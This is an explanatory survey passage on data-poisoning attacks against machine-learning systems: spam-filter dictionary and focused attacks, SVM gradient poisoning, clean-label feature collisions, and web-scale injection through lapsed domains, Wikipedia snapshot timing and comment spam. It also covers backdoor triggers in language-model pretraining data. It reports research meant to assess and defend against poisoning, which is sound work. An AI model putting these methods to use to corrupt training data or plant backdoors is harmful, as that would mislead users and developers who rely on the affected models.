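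The dictionary attack is optimal against a simplified SpamBayes that uses every word in a message, and nearly optimal against the real filter. To find the best word list for the real filter, an attacker would have to know the future messages and solve a hard combinatorial problem.

Some other filters violate the premises more seriously. Graham-Cumming describes filters that compute a word's spam probability as its share of all the words in the training spam. In such a filter, every word the attacker adds increases the total and lowers the share of all the others, so word scores interact. Graham-Cumming tested a related form of dilution on a simple filter that trained on its own decisions. After 341,700 spam messages, each with a single made-up word in the body, the filter's detection rate for real spam fell from 99.80% to under 97%, and it became slightly better at recognising ham. The new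 words made this filter more lenient, whereas the dictionary attack makes SpamBayes stricter.

POPFile counts each occurrence of a word in a message, while SpamBayes records only whether the word is present. Guillion and Graham-Cumming exploited this with three spam messages that each repeated a different common word 1,000 times. POPFile let them all through as ham. When the user reclassified them as spam, POPFile added 1,000 to each word's spam count. It then marked as spam a legitimate email that contained all three words. The researchers had picked the words from that email, so they demonstrated the attack only on a chosen target. But the result suggests that an attacker may poison POPFile more effectively by repeating words many times than by using many different words.

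The premise also fails for classifiers that fit the weights of all their words together, as many that minimise a total loss do, because changing one word's counts can then change the weights of others. A list of every word might still do harm, but the argument doesn't prove that it is the best attack.

The dictionary attack carries over to close relatives of SpamBayes. Nelson and colleagues note that BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm as SpamBayes and differ mainly in how they split messages into tokens. Barreno (2008) cautions in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* that the attack may have little overall effect on SpamAssassin, because SpamAssassin combines its learned score with other tests.

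### Testing the attack on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues took their mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages. The ham came largely from the energy company Enron, whose emails became public after investigators subpoenaed them. The corpus's creators took care to add spam without obvious artefacts that would distinguish it from the ham, which is an advantage over the mixed collections that Meyer criticised in the earlier padding experiment.

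In the main experiment, the researchers drew a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added increasing numbers of attack emails. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the mail into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They compared the poisoned filter with a clean one on the same held-out messages.

The attack was tested with three sets of words. The first was the 98,568-word English dictionary of the spelling checker GNU Aspell. The second was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The third simulated the ideal attack email, which contains every possible token.

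With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the messages, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. This figure appears to include ham marked "unsure". Nelson's thesis gives fuller results for the same amount of poison, from a slightly different set of experiments.

| Word source | Ham misclassified at 1% of messages |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| Usenet, 90,000 words | 37% |
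| Usenet, 25,000 words | 19% |
| Aspell, 98,568 words | 18% |

The shorter Usenet list worked as well as the Aspell dictionary with about a quarter of the words. Emails contain slang, names and misspellings that a standard dictionary leaves out, and they rarely contain most of the words in it. Only about 16,100 of the Aspell words occurred anywhere in the TREC corpus, compared with about 26,600 of the 90,000 Usenet words. More than four fifths of the Aspell list therefore could not have affected any test message.

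The gap between 37% and 96% also shows how far a real attacker was from the ideal. Many of the tokens that identify legitimate mail, such as names and header elements, aren't in a general word list.

Nelson and colleagues think that most users would get no benefit from keeping a filter that misclassified 18% or 37% of their legitimate mail. They did not test this on people, but it seems right at 37%, when a user would have to search the other folders for more than a third of their legitimate mail.

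Varying the size of the training set between 2,000 and 10,000 messages made little difference, as Barreno also reports, and varying the proportion of spam had little effect either. Nelson also ran the attack on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is roughly ten emails. Nelson reports those results separately for ham that the filter marked as spam and ham it marked as "unsure".

| Attack | Ham → ham | Ham → unsure | Ham → spam | Spam → spam |
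|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible token (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The poisoned filter caught more spam, because the attack raised the scores of words in spam as well as those in ham. An owner who monitored only how much spam got through would see an improvement. More than half of the misclassified ham in the Aspell and Usenet versions was marked "unsure", so the harm to a user depends partly on whether their email program leaves those messages in the inbox.

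### One per cent of the messages, most of the words

The headline figure of 1% is a share of messages, so it understates how much text the attack added. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set, and the Aspell version contained 7 times as many.

These figures imply that an average clean message had fewer than 300 tokens, so each Usenet attack email was more than 300 times as long. If attack emails were 1% of messages, they would have made up about three quarters of the tokens in the training data. The 25,000-word version added fewer tokens (204 emails contained 1.8 times as many as the original data), but it was also less effective.

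The number of messages is still the right measure of influence for SpamBayes. The program counts how many messages contain each word, so an email with 90,000 different words adds one to each of 90,000 counts, and its length does not dilute this effect. The length does make the email easier to detect, because a simple check could find a message with such an unusually large number of different words.

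An obvious defence is to leave very long messages out of training. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the TREC corpus had more than 5,000 tokens, although Nelson warns that the corpus lacks many of its original attachments, so real mail may be longer. An attacker could also split the dictionary across several emails. With a limit of 5,000 words, each complete copy of the 90,000-word list would take 18 emails, so the attacker would need 1,818 emails instead of 101, or about 15% of the training messages. The rare word in the earlier example would still reach a raw score of 0.88. A length limit would therefore not stop the attack, but the attacker would have to send many more emails, and the small number needed was the most striking part of the original result.

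### How filter developers reacted

The paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list within days of its presentation. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, summarised it and was interested but not alarmed. Mason had co-written the 2004 study with Stern and Shepherd, considered the new attack very similar, and had not seen spammers use that kind of attack in the four years since. Mason also wondered how big the messages had to be, and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter trains on per message. Mason thought it might be worth implementing one of the paper's defences, RONI, which tests how each new email affects the filter before training on it. Van Gasse (2008) replied that careful manual training already worked in much the same way, "just intuitively".

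Mason's point about motive is fair, though two posts don't show what developers in general think. A spammer whose attack succeeds still has to hope that the victim turns the filter off, and every other spammer then benefits too. Padding, by contrast, helps the sender's own message immediately. A business that wants to disrupt a competitor's email has a clearer reason to poison a filter, but it would probably prefer to attack particular messages.

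Nelson's thesis reports some evidence that people had tried the dictionary attack by 2010. Colleagues had received emails with many unusual words and no sales pitch, and training on them would probably have turned those words into signs of spam. Nelson calls this strong evidence that some of the messages may have been attacks, though far too few arrived to poison a large commercial filter. They could also have been ordinary padded spam whose sender forgot to include the advertisement.

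## Injection by an attacker who knows more: focused and optimised attacks

A dictionary attack needs very long emails because the attacker doesn't know which words the victim's legitimate mail will contain. An attacker who can guess some of the words in a particular message can get that message blocked with emails of ordinary length. An attacker who also knows the model can calculate which training examples would do the most harm.

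### Blocking a rival's bid

Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block competing bids. In this focused attack, the contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. If bids follow a common template, the contractor can guess much of the other wording too. After training on these emails, the filter treats the same words as signs of spam when they appear in a real bid. Most other mail still arrives normally, so the customer has little reason to suspect the filter.

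Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 2,500 spam and 2,500 ham messages, and the contractor then sends 300 emails. By the SpamBayes formula, the scores of three words in a rival's bid would change as follows.

| Word in the bid | Earlier appearances | In the attack emails? | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's name | 5 ham, 0 spam | Yes | 0.08 → 0.98 |
| "Delivery" | 250 ham, 25 spam | Yes | 0.09 → 0.54 |
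| "Scaffolding" | 5 ham, 2 spam | No | 0.31 → 0.29 |

The rival's name changes from a sign of ham to a strong sign of spam. The filter stops using "delivery" because its score is now in the neutral range. "Scaffolding", which the contractor didn't think of, looks slightly more legitimate than before. Nelson and colleagues also found that the spam scores of words in the attack emails typically rose far more than those of other words fell, which is why an attacker who knows only part of a message can still block it.

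The experiment targeted 20 legitimate emails chosen at random from the TREC corpus. For each target, it simulated an attacker who correctly guesses each word in it with a fixed probability, and added the attack emails to a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

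When the attacker used only 100 attack emails and guessed half the words in the target email, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. In another version of the experiment by the same group, the figure was close to 100%, so it is unclear how many emails the attack needs.

Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. The 16% is probably a misprint for 6%, because they varied the size of the attack in steps of two percentage points, and 100 and 300 emails match the 2% and 6% steps. Nelson's thesis describes the experiment with an inbox of 10,000 messages, which would make 300 emails 3%.

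Even at 6%, the attack adds little text, because each email needs only the words of one message. The contractor needs no access to the filter or its training data, but does need knowledge of the rivals' business, which somebody in the same trade may already have.

### Two nested problems

The contractor can predict what the filter will learn because SpamBayes trains by counting. Most models train by searching for the parameters that minimise a loss, so it is much harder to work out what effect an added example will have. Researchers write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

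max_P A(θ_P), where θ_P = argmin_θ L(D ∪ P, θ)

*D* is the clean training data and *P* is the set of examples the attacker adds. In the inner problem, on the right, the victim finds the parameters θ that minimise the training loss *L* on *D* and *P* combined. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses *P* to maximise the attacker's objective, *A*, for the resulting model. For an availability attack, *A* could be the model's loss on a separate set of ordinary examples.

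The poison examples count towards L, because the victim trains on them, but not towards A, because the attacker doesn't care how the model classifies them. Each candidate for P leads to a different model, so in principle the attacker has to train a new model to evaluate each one.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, used this approach to attack feature selection, the step that determines which measurements a model will use. In tests on detecting malicious PDF files, inserting less than 5% of poisoned samples made the features selected by LASSO, a popular method, almost random. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses the same two-level formulation to describe optimised attacks in a common framework.

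### Following the gradient

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a way to avoid trying candidates one by one. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Only the support vectors, which are mostly the examples closest to the boundary, determine where it goes. If the attacker moves a poison example slightly, the boundary usually moves slightly too, by an amount the attacker can calculate.

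Suppose a simplified malware detector uses a single measurement. The harmless training files measure 1, 2 and 3, and the malicious ones measure 7, 8 and 9. The boundary is at 5, halfway between 3 and 7. The attacker wants the detector to miss a malicious file that measures 6, and can add one training file labelled "harmless".

| Measurement of the added file | Boundary | Loss on the malicious file at 6 |
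|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 5.5 | 6.25 | 1.33 |

The loss here is the hinge loss, which support vector machines use in training. It is zero for a file well inside the correct side, 1 for a file exactly on the boundary, and more than 1 for a file on the wrong side. Adding a file at 2 has no effect, because the harmless file at 3 is still the closest one to the boundary. Once the added file is above 3, each small increase in its measurement raises the loss, so the attacker keeps increasing the measurement. Somewhere above 5, the detector starts to misclassify the target.

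A real example has many measurements, so the attacker calculates a gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. Biggio and colleagues start with a copy of an example from one class and give it the label of the other. They then repeatedly move the copy a short distance along the gradient, update the model and recalculate the gradient, until the increase in loss becomes negligible. The steps have to be small because the calculation holds only while the set of support vectors stays the same. The method finds a good poison example but not necessarily the best one, since the loss can have several peaks.

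They tested the attack on classifiers trained on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they present, a single poison image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the mislabelled copy before it was modified, so most of the damage came from the optimisation rather than the wrong label. The final images looked like blends of the two digits. For example, the lower part of a 7 had straightened to resemble a 1.

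This was an important result in 2012, but one image was about 1% of the training data, and the tiny training sets made the results vary a lot between runs. The attacker knew the algorithm and all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case. They suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead. They see the attacker's control over the label as an important practical limitation, because in many systems a trusted person assigns the labels. The method also produces only a list of measurements. For digits, that list is already an image, but for spam the attacker would still have to write an email that matched it.

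### Poison with the correct label

The focused attack is a clean-label attack because its messages are spam and the victim labels them correctly. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed how to carry out a clean-label attack with images that look normal.

The attack targeted transfer learning, a common shortcut in which a developer takes a neural network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and trains only its final layer for a new task. The other layers stay fixed and turn each image into a list of features, and the final layer draws a boundary between classes of features. In this experiment, the task was to tell dogs from fish.

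The attacker picks a target, such as a particular photo of a fish that the model should classify as a dog. They also pick an ordinary photo of a dog, the base, and alter it to find the image *x* that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here *t* is the target, *b* is the base and *f* gives an image's features. The first term brings the features of the altered photo close to those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the original dog photo, and β sets the weight of this second term. People still see a dog, but the fixed layers give the altered photo nearly the same features as the fish, which is known as a feature collision.

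A person then correctly labels the image as a dog. To fit that label, the final layer has to shift its boundary so that the altered photo is on the dog side. The target fish, which the attacker never changes, has almost the same features as the altered photo, so it ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues repeated this with 1,099 different targets, adding one poison image each time to a training set of 1,800 photos. The model misclassified the target every time, usually with very high confidence. Its accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack.

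The 100% success rate depended on the set-up. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

The attack was much harder when the victim retrained every layer of the network. A single poison image failed because retraining changed the earlier layers, so that the altered photo again had the features of its own class. The researchers therefore used about 50 poison images, each made from a different base with a faint copy of the target blended in. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs. Even then, the network started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the first clean-label attack to succeed against networks that the victim trained from scratch. It returned to the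 two-level problem and used an approximation, since an exact solution is intractable for deep networks.

### What the attacker has to know

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* separates knowledge of the training data, of the model, and of the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. According to the survey, earlier work did not explicitly mention the last kind, although some attacks depend on it. The three attacks above require quite different knowledge.

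| Attack | Training data | Model | Target | Label of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused attack | Not needed | How the filter uses words | Some of its words | Spam, which is correct |
| Support vector machine attack | All of it, or similar data | The learning algorithm | None in particular | Attacker chooses it |
| Feature collision | Not needed | The network and its parameters | The exact image | Correct |

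The feature-collision attack assumes that the attacker knows the network. This is plausible when the developer starts from a standard pretrained network, which an attacker can also obtain. Shafahi and colleagues point out that developers frequently build on a few such networks. The assumption is harder to justify when a developer trains a network privately.

Researchers often describe weaker attackers as having "limited knowledge", but these attackers can still know a lot. Xiao and colleagues use the term for an attacker who lacks the real training data but can collect similar data and knows the features and the algorithm. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, many so-called black-box attacks also assume partial knowledge of the data or the model, which the attacker uses to train a substitute model.

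Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, observed that earlier clean-label attacks had worked only for attackers with complete knowledge of the victim's model, and designed the convex polytope attack for unknown models. The attack uses several poison images whose features surround those of the target. The idea is that if another network gives all the surrounding images the same class, it should give the target that class too.

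Control over labels can also matter a great deal. Nelson's thesis includes a "pseudospam" attack in which the victim trains on the attacker's emails as ham (legitimate mail). With less than 10% of the training data, the attacker got almost 90% of their target spam through to the victim. An ordinary spammer would struggle to do this, because somebody has to mistake the attack emails for ham.

### Do the attacks survive realistic training?

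A survey of 28 organisations found that they were more worried about poisoning than about other attacks on machine learning. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues asked whether the published attacks justified that worry. They reproduced four attacks on image classifiers in conditions close to those of the original papers, then changed one condition at a time.

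The attacks were fragile. Developers commonly flip and crop training images at random to give a model more varied examples. This step alone cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Both attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time if the target was a mirror image of the photo the attacker had planned for. This is a serious problem for an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a physical object, because the camera will rarely capture exactly the expected image.

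Some of the "clean" poison also looked far from normal. One altered cat photo was unrecognisable, so a person checking the data might well have removed it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared six attacks under the same rules, with random targets and a strict limit on how much each pixel could change. For transfer learning, they pretrained the networks on one dataset and fine-tuned them on another, with 25 poison images among 2,500. For training from scratch, the attacker could use 500 poison images. Two of the attacks were backdoors, so they also needed a trigger in the target image. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

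| Attack | Original conditions | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
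| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Knowledge of the network made a large difference to the bullseye polytope attack, a newer relative of the convex polytope attack. Most of the attacks almost never worked against networks trained from scratch, and a few of the recorded successes may have been mistakes that an unpoisoned model would also have made. Witches' Brew was the exception, with a success rate of 26%. That would be poor for an attacker with one chance at one target, but quite useful for someone who could try many. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, Witches' Brew reached 32% from scratch and bullseye polytope 44%.

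The benchmark may also underestimate some attackers. It limits pixel changes so that the poison looks natural to people, but nobody looks at most of the images in a large web dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding automated detection may often matter more, and that researchers had hardly studied attacks designed to do this. Their results are good evidence that the success rates reported for the early attacks don't hold in ordinary training, but weaker evidence that ordinary training is safe, since the newest attacks in the comparison did best.

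Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, are sceptical for similar reasons. They criticise attacks that assume control of the entire training set, when a real attacker is likely to control only a few examples. They also doubt that the most effective and stealthy attacks can scale to large models, because the optimisation takes so much computation. Feature collision takes less, but they consider it usable only when the victim leaves the feature layers unchanged.

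However, Cinà and colleagues don't conclude that developers can relax. Researchers have tested few defences against attackers who know how the defence works, so nobody knows very well how strong those defences are. The real incidents they mention were also much cruder than the optimised attacks and didn't require anyone to calculate a gradient. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it, and extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to manipulate Google's image search. Cinà and colleagues also consider simple backdoors, in which the attacker adds a fixed pattern to some training images and changes their labels, more practical than many of the sophisticated attacks because they need virtually no knowledge of the model.

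In the 2026 study, attacks transferred unevenly between deepfake detectors, which gives little reason to think that unknown models have become easy to attack with computed poison. The study changed the inputs to finished models, not their training data, but an attacker who computes poison on a substitute model also relies on the substitute being similar to the target.

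## Injecting data through the open web

A computed poison example is useless to an attacker who can't get it into the victim's training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noted that a vast literature assumed this step, and found two ways an outsider with little money could carry it out, one using lapsed domain names and the other using Wikipedia. More recent work has looked at comment forms, which an attacker can use without knowing anything about a particular dataset.

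### Buying a lapsed domain

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, each with a caption, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. A developer who does this two years later gets whatever each address serves by then, which may not be what the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

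The easiest way to control an address is to own its domain. Registrations lapse when the owner stops paying, and anyone can then buy the name. The buyer can serve any picture from every listed address on that domain, and everyone who later downloads the dataset receives it. The buyer can't edit the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose domains where the pictures' captions already contain the right words. Carlini and colleagues confirmed that this is enough to mislead a model by training one on a privately altered copy of a dataset.

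They estimated the cost from registrars' prices in July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets they studied. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, though, $1,000 would have bought the domains of 0.1% of its images, because domains had expired during the nearly one year its maintainers took to collect it.

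This attack affects only people who download the listed pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out how many did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already tried this attack and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had both a new owner and changed images, but the owner was a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image. They searched LAION-400M less thoroughly, inspecting a few thousand of the millions of domains that hosted at least one changed image.

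These figures are now out of date. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The protection is incomplete, because LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked these checks.

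### Editing a page just before a snapshot

An attacker who doesn't own a page may still be able to change it for a few minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time would probably be gone before a developer collected it.

Developers normally collect Wikipedia from snapshots rather than the live site, because Wikipedia forbids crawling and publishes a complete snapshot of its articles twice a month. If a bad edit is on a page when the snapshot program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker times the edit to land just before the program reaches the page.

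The timing was predictable because the program worked through the English articles in a fixed order and at a steady rate, taking nearly a day. An article that it reached six hours into one run came up about six hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when the program would reach an article to within about half an hour. About 32% of the reversals they measured took more than an hour, so many edits would stay in place long enough for the program to reach them.

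From these two measurements, they estimated that an attacker could have put malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot. Most of the 35 other languages they analysed were more exposed, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict more accurately when the program will reach each page.

The 6.5% figure is better understood as the chance of success on an arbitrary article in one attempt, because administrators would have blocked any account or address that made enough bad edits to poison that share of Wikipedia. An attacker who cared about a few particular articles could try again at every snapshot. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's public records to infer how long bad edits last, and made no edits themselves. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia,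 acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested randomising the order of the snapshot or holding it back for review, but they don't report that Wikipedia adopted either change.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is now a small part of the training data for language models. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3, while pages from Common Crawl make up 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether an attacker could inject data into those ordinary web pages by using automated software to post comments on them.

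A comment has to get through several stages before a model trains on it. Graf and colleagues call their method of estimating its chances HALFLIFE:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor applies only to pages that met the earlier conditions. For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text, then ran a program that extracts a page's main text. The replacement survived in 71.9% of cases. They then applied the filters that produced Dolma 3, and about 5.5% of the remaining pages passed.

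| Condition | Share that meets it | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The overall estimate is therefore 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a comment stays in if its page passes. Pages with planted comments passed nearly as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%). Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly reword comments using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival, which makes sense if survival depends mostly on the rest of the page.

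Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 documents, the number that planted a backdoor in an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives about 190,000 pages. The attacker would have to post only about 6,400 comments, because 96.6% of those pages have no comments and the attacker would skip them.

The attack would be harder than this, partly because the 3.4% includes all pages that display comments, and many of those sites require an account to post. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%, let anyone comment without an account. If the same share applied to the main sample, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03% and the attacker would have to try more than 800,000 pages, though the number of comments posted would stay about the same. The sample also consists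 of pages that Common Crawl had already saved, whereas an attacker has to comment before a future visit that may never happen.

The biggest uncertainty is whether automated comments would get through on real websites. Graf and colleagues did not post any there, since live tests could have harmed the sites or their users. They instead set up their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and confirmed that automated comments went through and appeared in the extracted text. But a default installation on a researcher's computer has no moderator, while a busy blog may have one, along with a spam filter and a limit on how fast one visitor can post. These protections can't be seen in a saved page. The filtering estimate also comes from one developer's process, and another company might discard comments altogether.

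Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia has of Dolma 3. An attacker would reach that level only by successfully commenting on every suitable page in the crawl, so the figure is an upper bound. The estimate of a few thousand successful comments is more worrying, because spammers already operate on that scale.

### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

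Graf and colleagues found that advertising doesn't work for poisoning text, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on other people's pages. When a publisher sells space through an automated network, the page contains only an empty slot and a short script. The visitor's browser runs the script, which requests an advertisement and fills the slot. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so it saves the empty slot. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million slots on 330,567 saved pages.

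Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages with scripts running. Most ad slots now filled, but about three quarters held a frame from another website, whose contents don't become part of the surrounding page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but the researchers inspected it and found only Google's suggested links and stray program code, none of it from an advertiser. These results don't cover sponsored articles, which the site's owner publishes as ordinary text. An attacker could still use those, but would have to deal with each publisher, which is slow and leaves evidence.

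Even text that reaches a dataset may be changed before training, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four types of planted text by asking a model to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
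| An instruction repeated word for word | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer with a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed most of the text that depended on exact wording, because a model tidying up prose drops meaningless strings. It kept about two thirds of the brand claims, since a good paraphrase should preserve meaning. In the third test, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, though the trigger rarely did. Rewriting therefore blocks backdoors with odd triggers fairly well but blocks propaganda poorly, so Graf and colleagues used brand claims for their own training runs. The planted text shifted the models' preferences.

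### Poison as protest

Some people poison their own web pages because they object to AI companies collecting them. Artists can use Nightshade, a program that changes a picture in ways people don't notice, before posting it online. A text-to-image model trained on the picture learns a false association, such as between the word "dog" and the features of a cat. This is similar to the feature-collision attack, except that the artist has no particular victim in mind and relies on crawlers to collect the picture.

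*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for one prompt. It is much less clear whether the tool has damaged any model outside a laboratory, because the download count doesn't show how many altered pictures people posted or whether a company trained on them. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which protections of this kind weakened after simple processing, such as enlarging the image, or once the people training the model adapted to them. Artists are at a disadvantage because a posted picture stays the same while model developers can keep improving their processing.

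Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, targets language models. It generates a practically endless supply of faulty text and code, and asks website owners to hide links to this material in their pages so that crawlers will collect it. According to its website, its founders "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. Futurism reported that an anonymous source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Futurism also doubted that many sites would take part or that developers would struggle to filter out the material.

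Zhang and colleagues checked samples of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. They then ran the code through the process that prepared training data for StarCoder2, an open code model. The process kept 93.6% of the poisoned samples, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. It checks licences, formatting and duplication, and a program can pass all of those checks with a serious bug. However, this process was designed for GitHub code, while Poison Fountain distributes its code through websites, where other filters apply. The result is good evidence that common filters don't test whether code is correct, but it doesn't show how much of Poison Fountain's output ends up in training data.

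Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for material from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. These belonged to Poison Fountain and to tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in a maze of generated pages to waste its time. They found 564 distinct documents. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes had also entered FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. In the researchers' own tests, filters removed most tarpit text, but a trivial change in punctuation raised the share that survived from 16.4% to 91.9%.

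So the material does get into crawls, but in tiny amounts so far. The 564 documents aren't directly comparable to the 250 that planted a backdoor, because those 250 all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Documents with unrelated mistakes don't reinforce each other like that, and ordinary web data already contains a great deal of bad code. The movement is also smaller than its press coverage suggests. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI, and only 4.6% involved data poisoning, though their definition excludes most posts about Nightshade.

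TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that poisoning may harm the wrong people. Large AI companies filter their data heavily, while a hospital or a bank may train a model on a narrower dataset with fewer checks. This is plausible, though the article gives no example of such harm.

### Learned in training or found by a search

Reports that somebody has "poisoned" a chatbot often describe retrieval rather than training. Many chatbots can retrieve web pages relevant to a user's question and add their text to the model's input. The model then bases its answer on that text. Retrieval doesn't change the model, so a false page stops affecting answers once it disappears from the search results.

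In Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a journalist describes spending 20 minutes writing a web page that named its author the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. The chatbots must have found the page through a search, although Schneier presents this as poisoned training data. A developer needs much longer than a day to collect data, train a model on it and release the result.

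*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to say, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on the pages that the search has just found, so this error, too, probably came from bad search results rather than damage to a model.

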